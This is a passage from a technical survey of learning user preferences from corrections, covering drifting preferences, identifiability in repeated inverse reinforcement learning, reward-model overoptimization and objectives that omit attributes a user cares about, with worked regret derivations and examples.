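For d = 25, expected regret grows by 5 in each block of 25 rounds, or 0.2 per round. It reaches 65 after 325 rounds, 200 after 1,000 and 2,000 after 10,000. The better option is always worth 0.2 and the worse one −0.2, so the learner does no better than guessing, even though the user's corrections are perfect throughout.

The changes can also be gradual. Each attribute comes up only once every 25 rounds, so its weight can slide from the old value to the new one in between. The system receives exactly the same corrections and makes the same mistakes, but w* moves by only about √2/25, or 0.06, per round. If all the changing weights are a tenth as large, the drift and the regret per round both fall to a tenth, but total regret still grows without limit.

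If changes are rare and the user announces them, the system can restart its algorithm each time. With 25 attributes, regret is then at most 65/α in each period of constant preferences. Without a restart, the horizon-free proofs give no such guarantee. They measure the distance to w* with a matrix that grows along directions the user has corrected many times, so if she changes her mind about one of them, the distance can suddenly become very large.

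*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has a more optimistic result for simpler choices. If preferences switch at most K times, a system that updates after its first error following each switch makes on the order of K mistakes. One correction is enough there because it identifies the right action, whereas in the block example it reveals only one of 25 weights. The paper also proves that if a system gets no feedback on its actions, its expected loss grows in proportion to T even if preferences switch only once, because the switch can come at any time and nothing the system observes depends on when it happens. So a horizon-free bound is no reason to stop collecting corrections once the drafts look right, unless the user's preferences are certain to stay fixed.

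### Preferences that fluctuate around a fixed point

Someone who is a little stricter on some days than on others has preferences that travel a long way without getting anywhere. Path length makes this look much worse than it is. Suppose w*_t always stays within a distance ρ of some fixed weights w̄, and all vectors have length at most 1. *Derivation:* a correction that the user considers an improvement can be harmful according to w̄, but by no more than 2ρ, since the two attribute vectors differ by at most 2. The total corruption C relative to w̄ is therefore at most 2ρT. Measuring the gains with w*_t again instead of w̄ adds at most another 2ρT. The bound that follows from Sakaue's November algorithm, which holds for all fixed weights at once, then becomes

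```
total gain  ≤  2ρT + c · ( √d + d^(1/4) · √(2ρT) )
```

The algorithm doesn't need to know w̄ or ρ. If ρ = 0.01, the average gain is eventually at most about 0.02 per round, and the average regret is at most 0.02/α. If the user's weights jump back and forth across this small region in every round, P is 0.02T, and the perceptron's guaranteed bound is still 0.57 per round, even with the best reset interval.

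*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) applies a similar idea to short blocks of time, treating the drifting utility within each block as a fixed one with a small error.

### A changing utility or a changing context?

Sometimes a preference only appears to change. Suppose the employee writes to customers and to their lawyers. For customers her weights on brevity, formality and warmth are 3, 1 and 2, as before, but for lawyers she raises the weight on formality to 4. If the system ignores the recipient, w* seems to jump by 3 whenever she switches between the two groups, and the path length grows without limit.

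Her utility never changed. The attributes φ(x, y) can depend on the context as well as the reply, so the designer can add a fourth that equals formality when the recipient is a lawyer and zero otherwise. The fixed weights w* = (3, 1, 2, 3) then describe her behaviour with both kinds of recipient. *Derivation:* with every attribute between 0 and 1, the bound 13√d·R‖w*‖ rises from 146 to 249 in her units of utility. This increase applies only once, however often the recipient changes.

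Many apparent changes in a user's utility depend on context the system can observe, such as the date. Saha and Gupta motivate their work with viewers whose tastes depend on the time of day and the season. A system that knows the date can keep separate weights for each season. With 25 attributes, unit-length vectors and perfect corrections, regret is then at most 65 for each season's weights, or 260 in total, however many years pass. If the system started over every season instead, the bound would reach 2,600 after ten years.

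Extra attributes don't help when old preferences never return. To see this, suppose each block in the block example has its own copy of the d attributes. There are then T attributes, and the combined weight vector has length √(T/d). The horizon-free bound becomes 13√T·√(T/d) = 13T/√d, which grows linearly in T, like the lower bound. Separate attributes reduce regret only if the system can recognize a returning context and reuse what it learned there.

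Predictable changes are an intermediate case. For instance, a reader may want a little less formality with each message. As Zhang and colleagues describe, Hall and Willett replace path length with the total distance between the actual weights and those predicted by a model of how they change. If the model is accurate, this total stays small even when the weights move far.

The standard model excludes drift caused by the system's own outputs. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies a related case, in which the pair of options shown to a user affects her next context, and proves that this dependence increases the lowest achievable regret.

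## Does low regret mean that the system knows what the user wants?

When the user's utility stays fixed, the system's total loss can stay below 13√d however long the interaction lasts. The system may still not have learned w*, because regret includes only losses in the contexts that came up, and very different weights can lead to the same choices in those contexts.

Suppose warm replies have always needed more words, so that warmth equals 1 minus brevity for every available reply. The employee's weights on brevity, formality and warmth are 3, 1 and 2. A system with weights 0, 1 and −1 ranks all these replies exactly as she does, because both utilities rise with the sum of brevity and formality. Its regret is zero in every round, although it gives warmth a negative weight. Then a better language model makes replies that are both brief and warm possible. The choice set now contains (0.8, 0.5,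 0.9), worth 4.7 to her, and (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), worth 3.3. The system picks the second, colder reply and incurs a regret of 1.4.

Cai and colleagues note that w* cannot be identified in general, because no data can distinguish between objectives that lead to the same choices. The √d theorem of Gupta and colleagues limits the distance between the system's weights and w*, but only to 1.46R. Since the algorithm starts at most R away, the guarantee allows the weights to end up further from w* than they began.

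### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, but many reward functions usually explain her behaviour in a single task equally well. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore considers a system that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Her reward has an intrinsic part, w*, which is the same in every task and unknown to the system, and a task-specific part, b_t, which the system knows. For a self-driving car, b_t might reward parallel parking, while w* covers courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

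Each task has states, actions and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. The system proposes a policy, which specifies an action for every state. Let φ_t(π) be the vector of discounted shares of time that policy π spends in each state. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum, as in coactive learning:

```
value of π in task t  =  (w* + b_t) · φ_t(π)
loss in task t        =  (w* + b_t) · [ φ_t(best policy) − φ_t(proposed policy) ]
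```

If the loss is at most ε, the human accepts the policy and stays silent. If it is larger, she is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. She has to notice that something is wrong, but she doesn't have to say how wrong it is.

No set of tasks can determine w* completely, because adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no choice. The shares of time spent in each state always sum to 1, so every policy gains the same amount. Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only such ambiguity. If two reward functions w and w' differ by more than a constant, setting b_t = −w' makes all policies equally good under w' but leaves some state better than another under w. A task that offers a choice between those two states will reveal the difference.

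In their earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh call the harmless ambiguity "representational" and ambiguity that other tasks could resolve "experimental". The wrong sign on warmth is an example of experimental ambiguity.

### When the system chooses the tasks

A system that can design its own tasks can remove the experimental ambiguity quickly. Amin and colleagues fix one reference state with reward 0. From every other state, the human can either stay forever or move to the reference state. She stays in state s if w*(s) + b_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. By changing b_t(s), the system can run a binary search. If w*(s) = 0.3 and the system initially knows only that it lies between −1 and 1, the search begins like this:

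| Task reward b_t(s) | Human's choice | Remaining range for w*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each demonstration halves the range, so after n of them the midpoint is within 2^−n of the true value. Seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. A demonstration shows what the human does in every state, so the system can search for all the rewards at once, and the number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε is of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

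Fewer environments can be enough if people choose randomly but favour better actions, because the frequencies of their choices then also carry information about how much better an action is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing such people in two suitably different environments, or with two different discount rates, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of observations is enough to identify the reward. It also gives conditions under which a system can behave optimally in a new environment without having identified the reward.

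### When the tasks arrive on their own

An email assistant can't choose which complaints come in. Amin and colleagues model this with tasks that are chosen for the system, possibly by an adversary. The system may then be unable to identify w*. If the same task comes up every day, the system can copy the first demonstration forever and never make another mistake, but it learns nothing more about w*.

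Amin and colleagues can bound the number of mistakes, meaning losses above ε. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains w* and uses its centre w_t as its weights. After a mistake, let Δ_t be the difference in attributes between the demonstrated policy and the proposed one. As in the cutting-plane game, (w_t + b_t)·Δ_t is at most zero, but (w* + b_t)·Δ_t is now more than ε. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the task reward b_t and gives (w* − w_t)·Δ_t > ε. The system can therefore cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, discard the half where (w − w_t)·Δ_t is negative, and enclose the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid. With d attributes, the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one.

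The volume can't shrink forever, because the cuts never remove points very close to w*. Amin and colleagues assume that every weight lies between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values in each attribute vector sum to at most 1. The absolute values in Δ_t then sum to at most 2. For a discarded point w, (w* − w)·Δ_t is more than ε, so at least one of its weights differs from the true one by more than ε/2. The region that remains always contains a ball of radius ε/4, while the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. Comparing their volumes gives

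```
number of mistakes  ≤  2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)
```

which is of order d² log(d/ε). With three attributes and ε = 0.1, the system makes at most 101 mistakes.

For the lower bound, nature tests one attribute at a time. The system must decide whether w*_j + b_j is positive, and nature sets b_j so that both answers are about equally likely given everything revealed so far. One pass through all d attributes causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the range of each weight. This can continue for about log₂(1/ε) passes, so the expected number of mistakes is at least of order d log(1/ε). When the system chooses the tasks, it avoids the factor d because one demonstration answers a question about every state.

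This derivation closes the gap between d² and d by using a different centre. Suppose the system keeps the exact region that remains after each cut and uses its centre of gravity as w_t. Every cut then removes at least 1/e of the volume, by a theorem of Grünbaum. The region starts as a cube with sides of 2 and always contains a cube with sides of ε/2, so the number of mistakes is at most 2.2 · d · ln(4/ε). This matches the order of the lower bound, but the centre of gravity is much harder to compute than the centre of an ellipsoid.

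In practice, a person would demonstrate a single sequence of actions, not a whole policy. If she started from the beginning of the task, she might never reach the state where the system went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have her take over in that state. Since one sequence is a noisy sample of her policy, the system averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. The bound on mistakes rises to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

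### When supervision can end

If no possible task could lead to another mistake, the system's weights are within ε of the true ones. Amin and colleagues prove this by setting b_t = −w_t, which makes the system indifferent between all policies. If some weight were off by more than ε, a task that depended only on that weight could then produce a loss above ε. However, a record of past tasks can't show that no possible task would lead to another mistake, and a system that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that this condition holds.

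Amin and colleagues also consider a system that can set the task rewards in a fixed environment. The accuracy it can achieve depends on how much the options differ in every direction, measured by the smallest singular value of the centred attribute vectors. For K options, the error in each weight is at most ε√((K − 1)/2) divided by this singular value. The guarantee takes on the order of d² log(d/ε) rounds and assumes that ties go against the system, so that its errors show up.

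For the options (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), we derive a smallest singular value of 0.58 and an error of at most 1.7ε. If the third option is (0, 0.01) instead, the singular value drops to 0.007 and the bound rises to 141ε. When ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.41, which barely constrains a weight between −1 and 1. The second attribute hardly affects any available choice, so the system can act well in this environment without knowing that attribute's weight. It would be unsafe to end supervision and then move the system to an environment where the attribute varies more.

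### From total regret to a count of mistakes

A regret bound also limits the number of mistakes. If N rounds each lose more than ε, together they lose more than Nε, so

```
number of rounds that lose more than ε  ≤  total regret / ε
```

With unit-length vectors and a hundred attributes, total regret is at most 130, and at most 1,300 rounds can lose more than 0.1. This figure isn't comparable with Amin and colleagues' bound, because their weight vector can have length √d.

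*Derivation:* attribute vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have length at most 1. Replacing unit-length weights with weights of length up to √d multiplies the bound of 13√d by √d. In the cutting-plane game the known task reward cancels, just as in the ellipsoid proof, and rounds in which the human stays silent don't count. The algorithm with revocation therefore makes at most 13d/ε mistakes in this setting. For a hundred attributes, the three guarantees are:

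| ε | Ellipsoid | Centre of gravity | From total regret, 13d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121,000 | 800 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 167,500 | 1,310 | 130,000 |
| 0.001 | 214,000 | 1,810 | 1,300,000 |

The count derived from regret grows much faster as ε shrinks. However, a mistake bound for a single ε does not limit losses smaller than ε. A system that loses just under 0.1 in every round makes no mistakes at ε = 0.1, but its regret after a million rounds is almost 100,000. If the human corrects every suboptimal proposal, the regret bound limits these small losses too.

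*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) compares PAC and regret guarantees for reinforcement learning. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill object that regret doesn't distinguish a few severe errors from many small ones, although a doctor would want to distinguish rare, severe complications from frequent, minor side effects. A regret of 130 could come from 65 rounds that each lose the maximum of 2, or from 13,000 rounds that each lose 0.01. They also show that an algorithm whose regret bound grows with the number of rounds may make severe mistakes infinitely often. A horizon-free bound rules this out because, for every positive ε, it limits the number of losses above ε.

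Finite total regret doesn't guarantee that the system eventually stops making mistakes of every size. If the loss halves in every round, the total is finite but no proposal is ever the best one. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) bounds the number of suboptimal proposals by assuming a margin. Under some fixed weights, not necessarily the user's, her choice must beat every other candidate by at least γ in every context. Integer linear programs, where the options consist of whole-number quantities, always have such a margin if the best option is always unique. If the margin holds under the user's own weights w*, every suboptimal proposal adds at least γ to the regret, so there can be at most (total regret)/γ of them.

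### A long clean record

A horizon-free bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues point out in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) that a standard cutting-plane method may quickly receive a cut that passes close to w*, with no guarantee that later cuts will too.

Suppose the email assistant measures a fourth attribute, whether a reply admits legal liability. The employee's weights, scaled to unit length, are about (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.985). For 9,999 rounds, no available reply admits liability. The assistant learns the first three weights exactly within 50 rounds and makes no mistakes in the next 9,949. The fourth weight is still at its initial value of zero because no correction has involved that attribute.

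In round 10,000, a customer threatens to sue. Two possible replies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9), and the second is slightly warmer because it apologizes and accepts the blame. The assistant scores the second reply 0.01 higher and chooses it, which adds 0.88 to its total regret. No earlier round could have added more than 0.35. The bound of 13√4 = 26 still holds, and average regret rises by less than 0.0001.

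If contexts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, 9,949 rounds without a mistake would give 95 percent confidence that the assistant errs in less than about 0.03 percent of rounds. The regret theorems don't assume such a distribution, so they allow the next context to be unlike all the earlier ones. Even under that assumption, the confidence limit applies only to how often the assistant errs, not to how much harm an error does.

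Losses can also be spread over a very long time. The adversary from the √d lower bound can separate its questions with any number of rounds in which only one reply is available. With a hundred attributes and one question every 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is still 10, but it takes about a million rounds to accumulate, and half of it comes in the second half of those rounds.

Neither the system nor the user can tell how much of the limit remains, because neither observes regret. The matrix H in Cai and colleagues' algorithm gives a partial warning. Along the fourth attribute, H still has its starting value of 1 in round 10,000, so a designer could make the assistant ask for approval before sending a reply that differs from the others on that attribute. But H grows only after corrections, so a low value can also mean that the assistant has been right about the attribute all along.

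### Low training error and high regret

Many systems learn a reward from a fixed set of data and then optimize it. The reward can fit the data almost perfectly and still lead to bad choices. For instance, the loss that Bärmann and colleagues minimize depends only on scores under the system's own weights. If all weights are zero, the loss is zero for any data, but the system's choices are arbitrary. Kitaoka distinguishes regret in this training loss from regret in the user's utility because a bound on one doesn't imply a bound on the other. His theorems bound the sum of the two regrets, as in the cutting-plane game.

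Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors options that the reward overrates. Suppose a language model writes a worthless reply once in 10,000 attempts, and a learned reward overrates this reply by 1, placing it above all others, but scores every other reply correctly. The mean squared error on the model's replies is only 0.0001. If the system generates 100 replies to each email and sends the one with the highest reward, it sends the worthless one about 1 percent of the time. This rises to 63 percent with 10,000 replies and to almost 100 percent with 100,000.

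Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a better selection method can't always make up for errors in the learned reward. Let E be the learned reward's mean squared error on the model's own responses, and let C measure how rarely the model produces the responses that a comparison policy would give. For any selection method, there are cases in which regret is at least ¼√(C·E). If the best response appears once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and with E = 0.0001 the regret can be at least 0.25. In tests on school mathematics problems, as N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the learned reward kept rising. Huang and colleagues' method, which limits how far selection moves from the model's usual responses, avoids this decline.

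Higher training accuracy can also fail to improve final performance for a different reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which a reward model that ranked all outputs correctly but gave them very similar scores trained a worse language model than less accurate reward models did.

In coactive learning, the user corrects the output the optimizer selected. If the system overrates a worthless reply enough to rank it first, it presents that reply, and the user's correction addresses the error. By the inequality behind the cutting-plane game, the user's gain is at most (w* − w_t)·Δ_t. A correction can therefore bring a large gain only if the system's weights are badly wrong along Δ_t, the direction in which the algorithm then changes them. A fixed data set, by contrast, may contain hardly any examples of the outputs on which the system's errors do the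 most harm.

Collecting new data or updating the reward during language-model training can bring the same benefit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward fitted to the initial model's outputs becomes unreliable as training changes those outputs. Periodically refitting the reward, with more weight on the old examples that the current model is likely to produce, improved results for summaries and chat.

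In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much new data helps when learning from comparisons between pairs of responses. In the worst case, learning only from the initial model's responses takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C again measures how well the initial model covers the target. If each batch comes from the current model, about C·ln(1/ε) comparisons are enough. For ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C falls from 10,000 to about 4.6. The analysis assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the user's reward exactly.

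## What if the objective cannot express an attribute the user cares about?

The regret bounds for corrections also assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that some setting of the system's weights reproduces the user's utility. This assumption fails, and the model is misspecified, when the user cares about an attribute that the system doesn't measure. She may then have to correct the same failure repeatedly, because the system has no weight it can adjust to avoid it.

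### Zero weight or no weight at all

In the liability example, the assistant gave an important attribute a weight of zero because no correction had involved it. The first correction that does involve it would change that weight. The preference perceptron starts with every weight at zero, so its regret bound already covers this kind of omission. Measuring a fourth attribute as a precaution raises the bound 13√d only from 22.5 to 26.

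If an assistant doesn't measure whether a reply reveals another customer's name, its objective has no weight for that attribute that corrections could change. The assistant learns only to write shorter emails from the employee's deletions, and its objective still doesn't penalize revealing a name in a short email. The same happens if the assistant can detect names but its designer has fixed their weight at zero.

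*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because she wants the cup close to the table, but the robot's objective doesn't include the distance to the table. Some robots track how likely each possible set of weights is instead of settling on one, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the available sets without testing whether any of them is right.

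### What the omission adds to regret

Let φ be the attributes the system measures and ψ those it doesn't. The user's utility is w·φ + v·ψ, where w and v are her weights on the measured and unmeasured attributes. Correction t changes φ by Δφ_t and ψ by Δψ_t, but the perceptron adds only Δφ_t to its weights.

*Derivation:* as in the original perceptron proof, the length of the system's weights is at most 2R√T. Their product with w now adds up only the visible part of her gains:

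```
w·w_{T+1}  =  Σ w·Δφ_t  =  Σ [ (gain in round t) − v·Δψ_t ]  ≤  2R‖w‖√T
```

If her corrections are α-informative for her full utility, up to the slack ξ_t, then

```
cumulative regret  ≤  (1/α) · ( 2R‖w‖√T + Σ ξ_t + Σ v·Δψ_t )
```

The last sum is the total value of improvements in attributes that the objective can't express. Suppose the employee removes a customer's name from one draft in ten, and each removal is worth 0.5 to her. The sum then grows by 0.05 per round on average. With α = 0.5 and no slack, the bound on average regret levels off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero. If she overlooks the names, Δψ_t is zero, but if her correction falls short of the fraction α as a result, the shortfall counts as slack. The sum can also be negative if she gives up some of an attribute the objective can't express to improve one it can.

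Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that their original theorem holds for any w*, as long as the slack is defined using the same w*. We can also choose the split between w·φ and the rest. If every extra paragraph adds the same number of names, a penalty on length can replace a penalty on names, and the last sum is zero. An omitted attribute therefore adds to regret only to the extent that no weighted sum of the visible attributes predicts it.

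Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions*, use this kind of predictability when data are incomplete. They study a linear bandit, where the system learns from noisy rewards for its choices, but it observes each attribute of each option only with probability p. In general, its regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. But if the complete attribute vectors all lie in a space of m dimensions, the system can learn this space from the incomplete vectors and fill in the gaps. Regret then grows like √T, up to logarithms, with m in place of the number of attributes. The part of this √T term due to the gaps is proportional to 1/p². The method requires p > 0, so it does not cover attributes that the system never measures.

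### An example where learning never finishes

Suppose there is one visible attribute and one invisible one, and utility is φ + ψ. Two contexts alternate:

- Context 1 offers (φ, ψ) = (1, 0), worth 1, or (0.8, 1), worth 1.8.
- Context 2 offers (1, 0), worth 1, or (0.2, 0), worth 0.2.

A system with a positive weight on φ chooses (1, 0) both times and is wrong in context 1. With a negative weight it is right in context 1 and wrong in context 2. Either mistake costs 0.8, so any fixed nonzero weight loses 0.8 every two rounds, however many corrections arrive. The perceptron doesn't settle on a weight at all. Here is its path if ties go to (1, 0):

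| Round | Context | Weight before | Presented | Correction | Regret | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | (1, 0) | none | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | none | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
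| 8 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | none | 0 | 0 |

The pattern repeats every eight rounds. Each correction in context 2 raises the weight by 0.8, and four corrections in context 1 bring it back down. The system makes five mistakes in those eight rounds and loses 0.5 per round on average, more than the 0.4 it would lose with a fixed weight. The derived bound is 2√T + T/2. The T/2 term arises because the corrections restore ψ four times in every eight rounds, and it equals the actual regret.

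Adding φ² as an attribute would solve this particular problem, because the weighted sum 1.7φ − φ² ranks 0.8 above 1 and 1 above 0.2. This works only because the two contexts offer different values of φ. Suppose context 2 offered (0.8, 0) instead of (0.2, 0), and a coin toss decided which context comes up. The system would get the values 1 and 0.8 every time, with no sign of which is better. *Derivation:* its best strategy is always to present 0.8, which has a regret of 0.2 in half of all rounds. No algorithm that uses only φ can get below an average regret of 0.1.

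The variable-metric algorithms can't avoid this loss either. A correction that restores ψ at the expense of φ looks like a mistake when judged by φ alone, so it counts as corruption, and this corruption never ends. Cai and colleagues explain that the steps of their version shrink so quickly that its weights can move only a limited distance in total. Misleading corrections can use up that distance, and the system may then keep losing utility in every round even if all later corrections are right. A designer who adds the missing attribute after many rounds should therefore restart this algorithm.

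### When the omitted attribute matters only a little

How small does an omission have to be before it stops mattering? Most of the work on this concerns linear bandits. Suppose the best weighted sum of d attributes is wrong by at most ε for every option. One might expect a loss of about ε per round. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that it can be about ε√d. With k options, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

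```
√( dT · log(Tk) )  +  ε√d · T · log T
```

and no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when k is comparable to T.

Du and colleagues first described the search problem that causes this difficulty. A space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose each option has a different one of these directions as its attribute vector, and one hidden option is worth 1 while all the others are worth 0. If the weights are the hidden option's attributes, the weighted sum equals 1 for that option and is within ε of 0 for every other. The rewards are therefore linear in the attributes to within ε, but the system can't tell from the attributes which option is the good one, so it has to try about half the options on average. With a thousand attributes, finding an option within 2ε of the best can take more than 10¹³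 trials.

If there is no noise, a system that only has to find an option within about 91ε of the best can do so with far fewer trials, about 7,750 if they are well chosen. It predicts the value of every other option from a weighted sum of the trial results. With well-chosen trials, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d), so errors of size ε in the results change a prediction by at most ε√(2d). A system that only had to predict rewards for randomly drawn options would avoid the factor √d, because only its average error would matter.

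Corrections also avoid this factor, by the following derivation. If the invisible part v·ψ is always between −ε and ε, a correction can change it by at most 2ε. Without slack, the bound on average regret then approaches 2ε/α, whatever the number of attributes. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.5 this is 0.04, whereas ε√d is 0.32 for a thousand attributes. Corrections avoid the factor because the user does the searching. In the problem with the hidden option, only that option improves on a worthless proposal, so a user with α-informative feedback has to find it herself.

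Later work on bandits examines when the linear term disappears. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) assume that the best option beats every other by at least Δ. If the error is below about Δ/√d, regret is of order d²/Δ up to logarithmic factors, the same as without any error. Above this threshold, efficient learning is impossible.

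*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) allows larger errors for worse options. The error for each option can be at most a fraction ρ of the amount by which that option falls short of the best. If ρ is at most of order 1/√d, regret grows like √T again. The best option has no shortfall, so the model must be exactly right about it, and the best option always gets the highest score. The example with two contexts fails this condition because every weight on φ puts the wrong option first in one of the contexts.

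A gap between the best object and the rest also limits suboptimal proposals when the user gives corrections. To derive a bound, suppose the user always returns the best object, which beats every other by at least Δ, and the invisible part is again at most ε in size, with 2ε below Δ. Every correction then improves the visible part w·φ by at least Δ − 2ε. For unit-length vectors, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues limits the total visible improvement to 13√d, so the system makes at most 13√d/(Δ − 2ε) suboptimal proposals, however long the interaction lasts. With d = 100, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 433. The objective can therefore omit an attribute that never decides which object is best, and the system will still make only a limited number of suboptimal proposals.

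### Letting the user name what is missing

If an omitted attribute does determine which object is best, the system needs a way to add it. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets the user explain some of her corrections and turns each explanation into a new attribute. In the paper's trip-planning example, a traveller who replaces a visit to Central Park with one to a museum might explain that she prefers indoor activities in winter. The new attribute records whether a trip takes place in winter and includes an indoor activity.

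Each round has five steps:

1. The system presents the object with the highest score under its current attributes and weights.
2. The user returns an improved object, and the system stores the pair.
3. The system checks whether any set of weights on its current attributes would rank the improved object first in every stored pair.
4. If no set does, it asks the user why her latest version is better. It adds her answer as an attribute with weight zero.
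5. It makes the usual perceptron update, including the new attribute.

In the example with two contexts, the first correction is consistent with any negative weight on φ. The second requires a positive weight, so the system asks for an explanation. But (1, 0) and (0.2, 0) differ only in φ, so the user has no new attribute to name. In round three she replaces (1, 0) with (0.8, 1) and can name ψ. The weights change from (0.6, 0) to (0.4, 1), and the system makes no further mistakes. Its total regret stays at 2.4, which the ordinary perceptron exceeds within five rounds.

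The regret bound of Teso and colleagues is

```
average regret  ≤  2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)  +  (1 / αT) · Σ (ξ_t + η_t)
```

where w* covers all the attributes that the user cares about, and R limits the length of the complete attribute vector. The term η_t is the part of the user's gain that comes from attributes the system still lacks in round t. It is the same quantity as v·Δψ_t, except that ψ gets shorter each time she names something. The proof is also the same. If she has named everything by round 50, Σ η_t stops growing there and average regret falls to zero at the usual rate, as long as the average slack also vanishes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens. If some attribute stays missing and keeps affecting her corrections, average regret may level off above zero.

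The method works only if the user can name an attribute that explains a substantial part of the difference between two objects. She doesn't need to know all her criteria beforehand, and seeing proposals may help her discover them. The system also needs an interface that turns her words into something it can compute for every object it might propose. For customers' names, this means a reliable detector, and any names it misses remain part of ψ.

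The check in step three can mistake careless corrections for a missing attribute. A few such corrections may contradict one another under any set of attributes, and the system might then ask for an explanation in every round. Teso and colleagues didn't see this in their tests, and a more elaborate check that estimated the likelihood of noise brought no improvement. The check can also overlook a missing attribute, because the omission may not cause a contradiction. If every email from which the employee removed a name also became shorter, a preference for brevity explains all her edits, and the system never asks for an explanation.

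Bobu and colleagues use a gradual measure instead of a yes-or-no check. Their robot estimates both the weights and how well its best explanation accounts for what the person did. If every set of weights makes the person's correction look almost random, the objective may be missing an attribute, and the robot can learn less from that correction. They acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing attribute for slight noise, especially when the objective is flexible enough to explain almost any single correction. Only a larger and more varied set of corrections would then reveal the missing attribute.

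### Tests with simulated users

Teso and colleagues first tested coactive critiquing on a 100 by 100 grid with 50 rectangles. Each rectangle was an attribute, and 20 simulated users had random positive or negative preferences for points inside each one. To avoid giving the method an easy task, the researchers had the users make the smallest change that improved a proposal, with some noise in their judgement. When asked for an explanation, the users were more likely to name attributes that had contributed more to the improvement.

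Coactive critiquing started with 2 attributes and had acquired about 30 by the time its median loss reached zero, after 41 rounds. Ordinary coactive learning needed only 11 rounds with all 50 attributes, but never reached zero with 80 percent of them or fewer. Coactive critiquing overtook the 80 percent version after 18 rounds, when it had only 14 attributes, so the usefulness of the attributes evidently mattered more than their number. Using the consistency check to decide when to ask led to lower losses, with fewer questions, than asking in a randomly chosen 75 percent of rounds.

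In the second test, the system planned trips through ten Italian cities with 15 possible activities. It began with 25 attributes, such as the time spent in each city, and could acquire 92 more, including total cost and travel time. From round 50 on, it did about as well as ordinary coactive learning with 60 percent of the attributes, although it had acquired about 20 and the other system had about 75.

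Both experiments show that a growing set of attributes can replace a large fixed one if users name relevant attributes. The simulated users could always do this because the programme chose their explanations from a complete list. An employee who feels that a draft is wrong but can't say why would provide much less information.

Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019), in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, calculate how regret depends on how quickly users reveal the relevant attributes. Their users rate an article and highlight words that influenced the rating. The system can already measure every possible attribute but uses only those that users have marked. If a randomly chosen article reveals each of the k relevant attributes with probability at least p, regret over T rounds is of order k√T + 1/p², up to logarithms. When p is 0.01, the second term is 10,000. Marking k′ irrelevant words by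 mistake only changes k to k + k′, but regret can grow linearly if a relevant word is never marked. The algorithm therefore keeps showing random articles, with a probability that falls like 1/√t in round t, so that users can reveal attributes they have not yet marked.

### If new attributes never stop arriving

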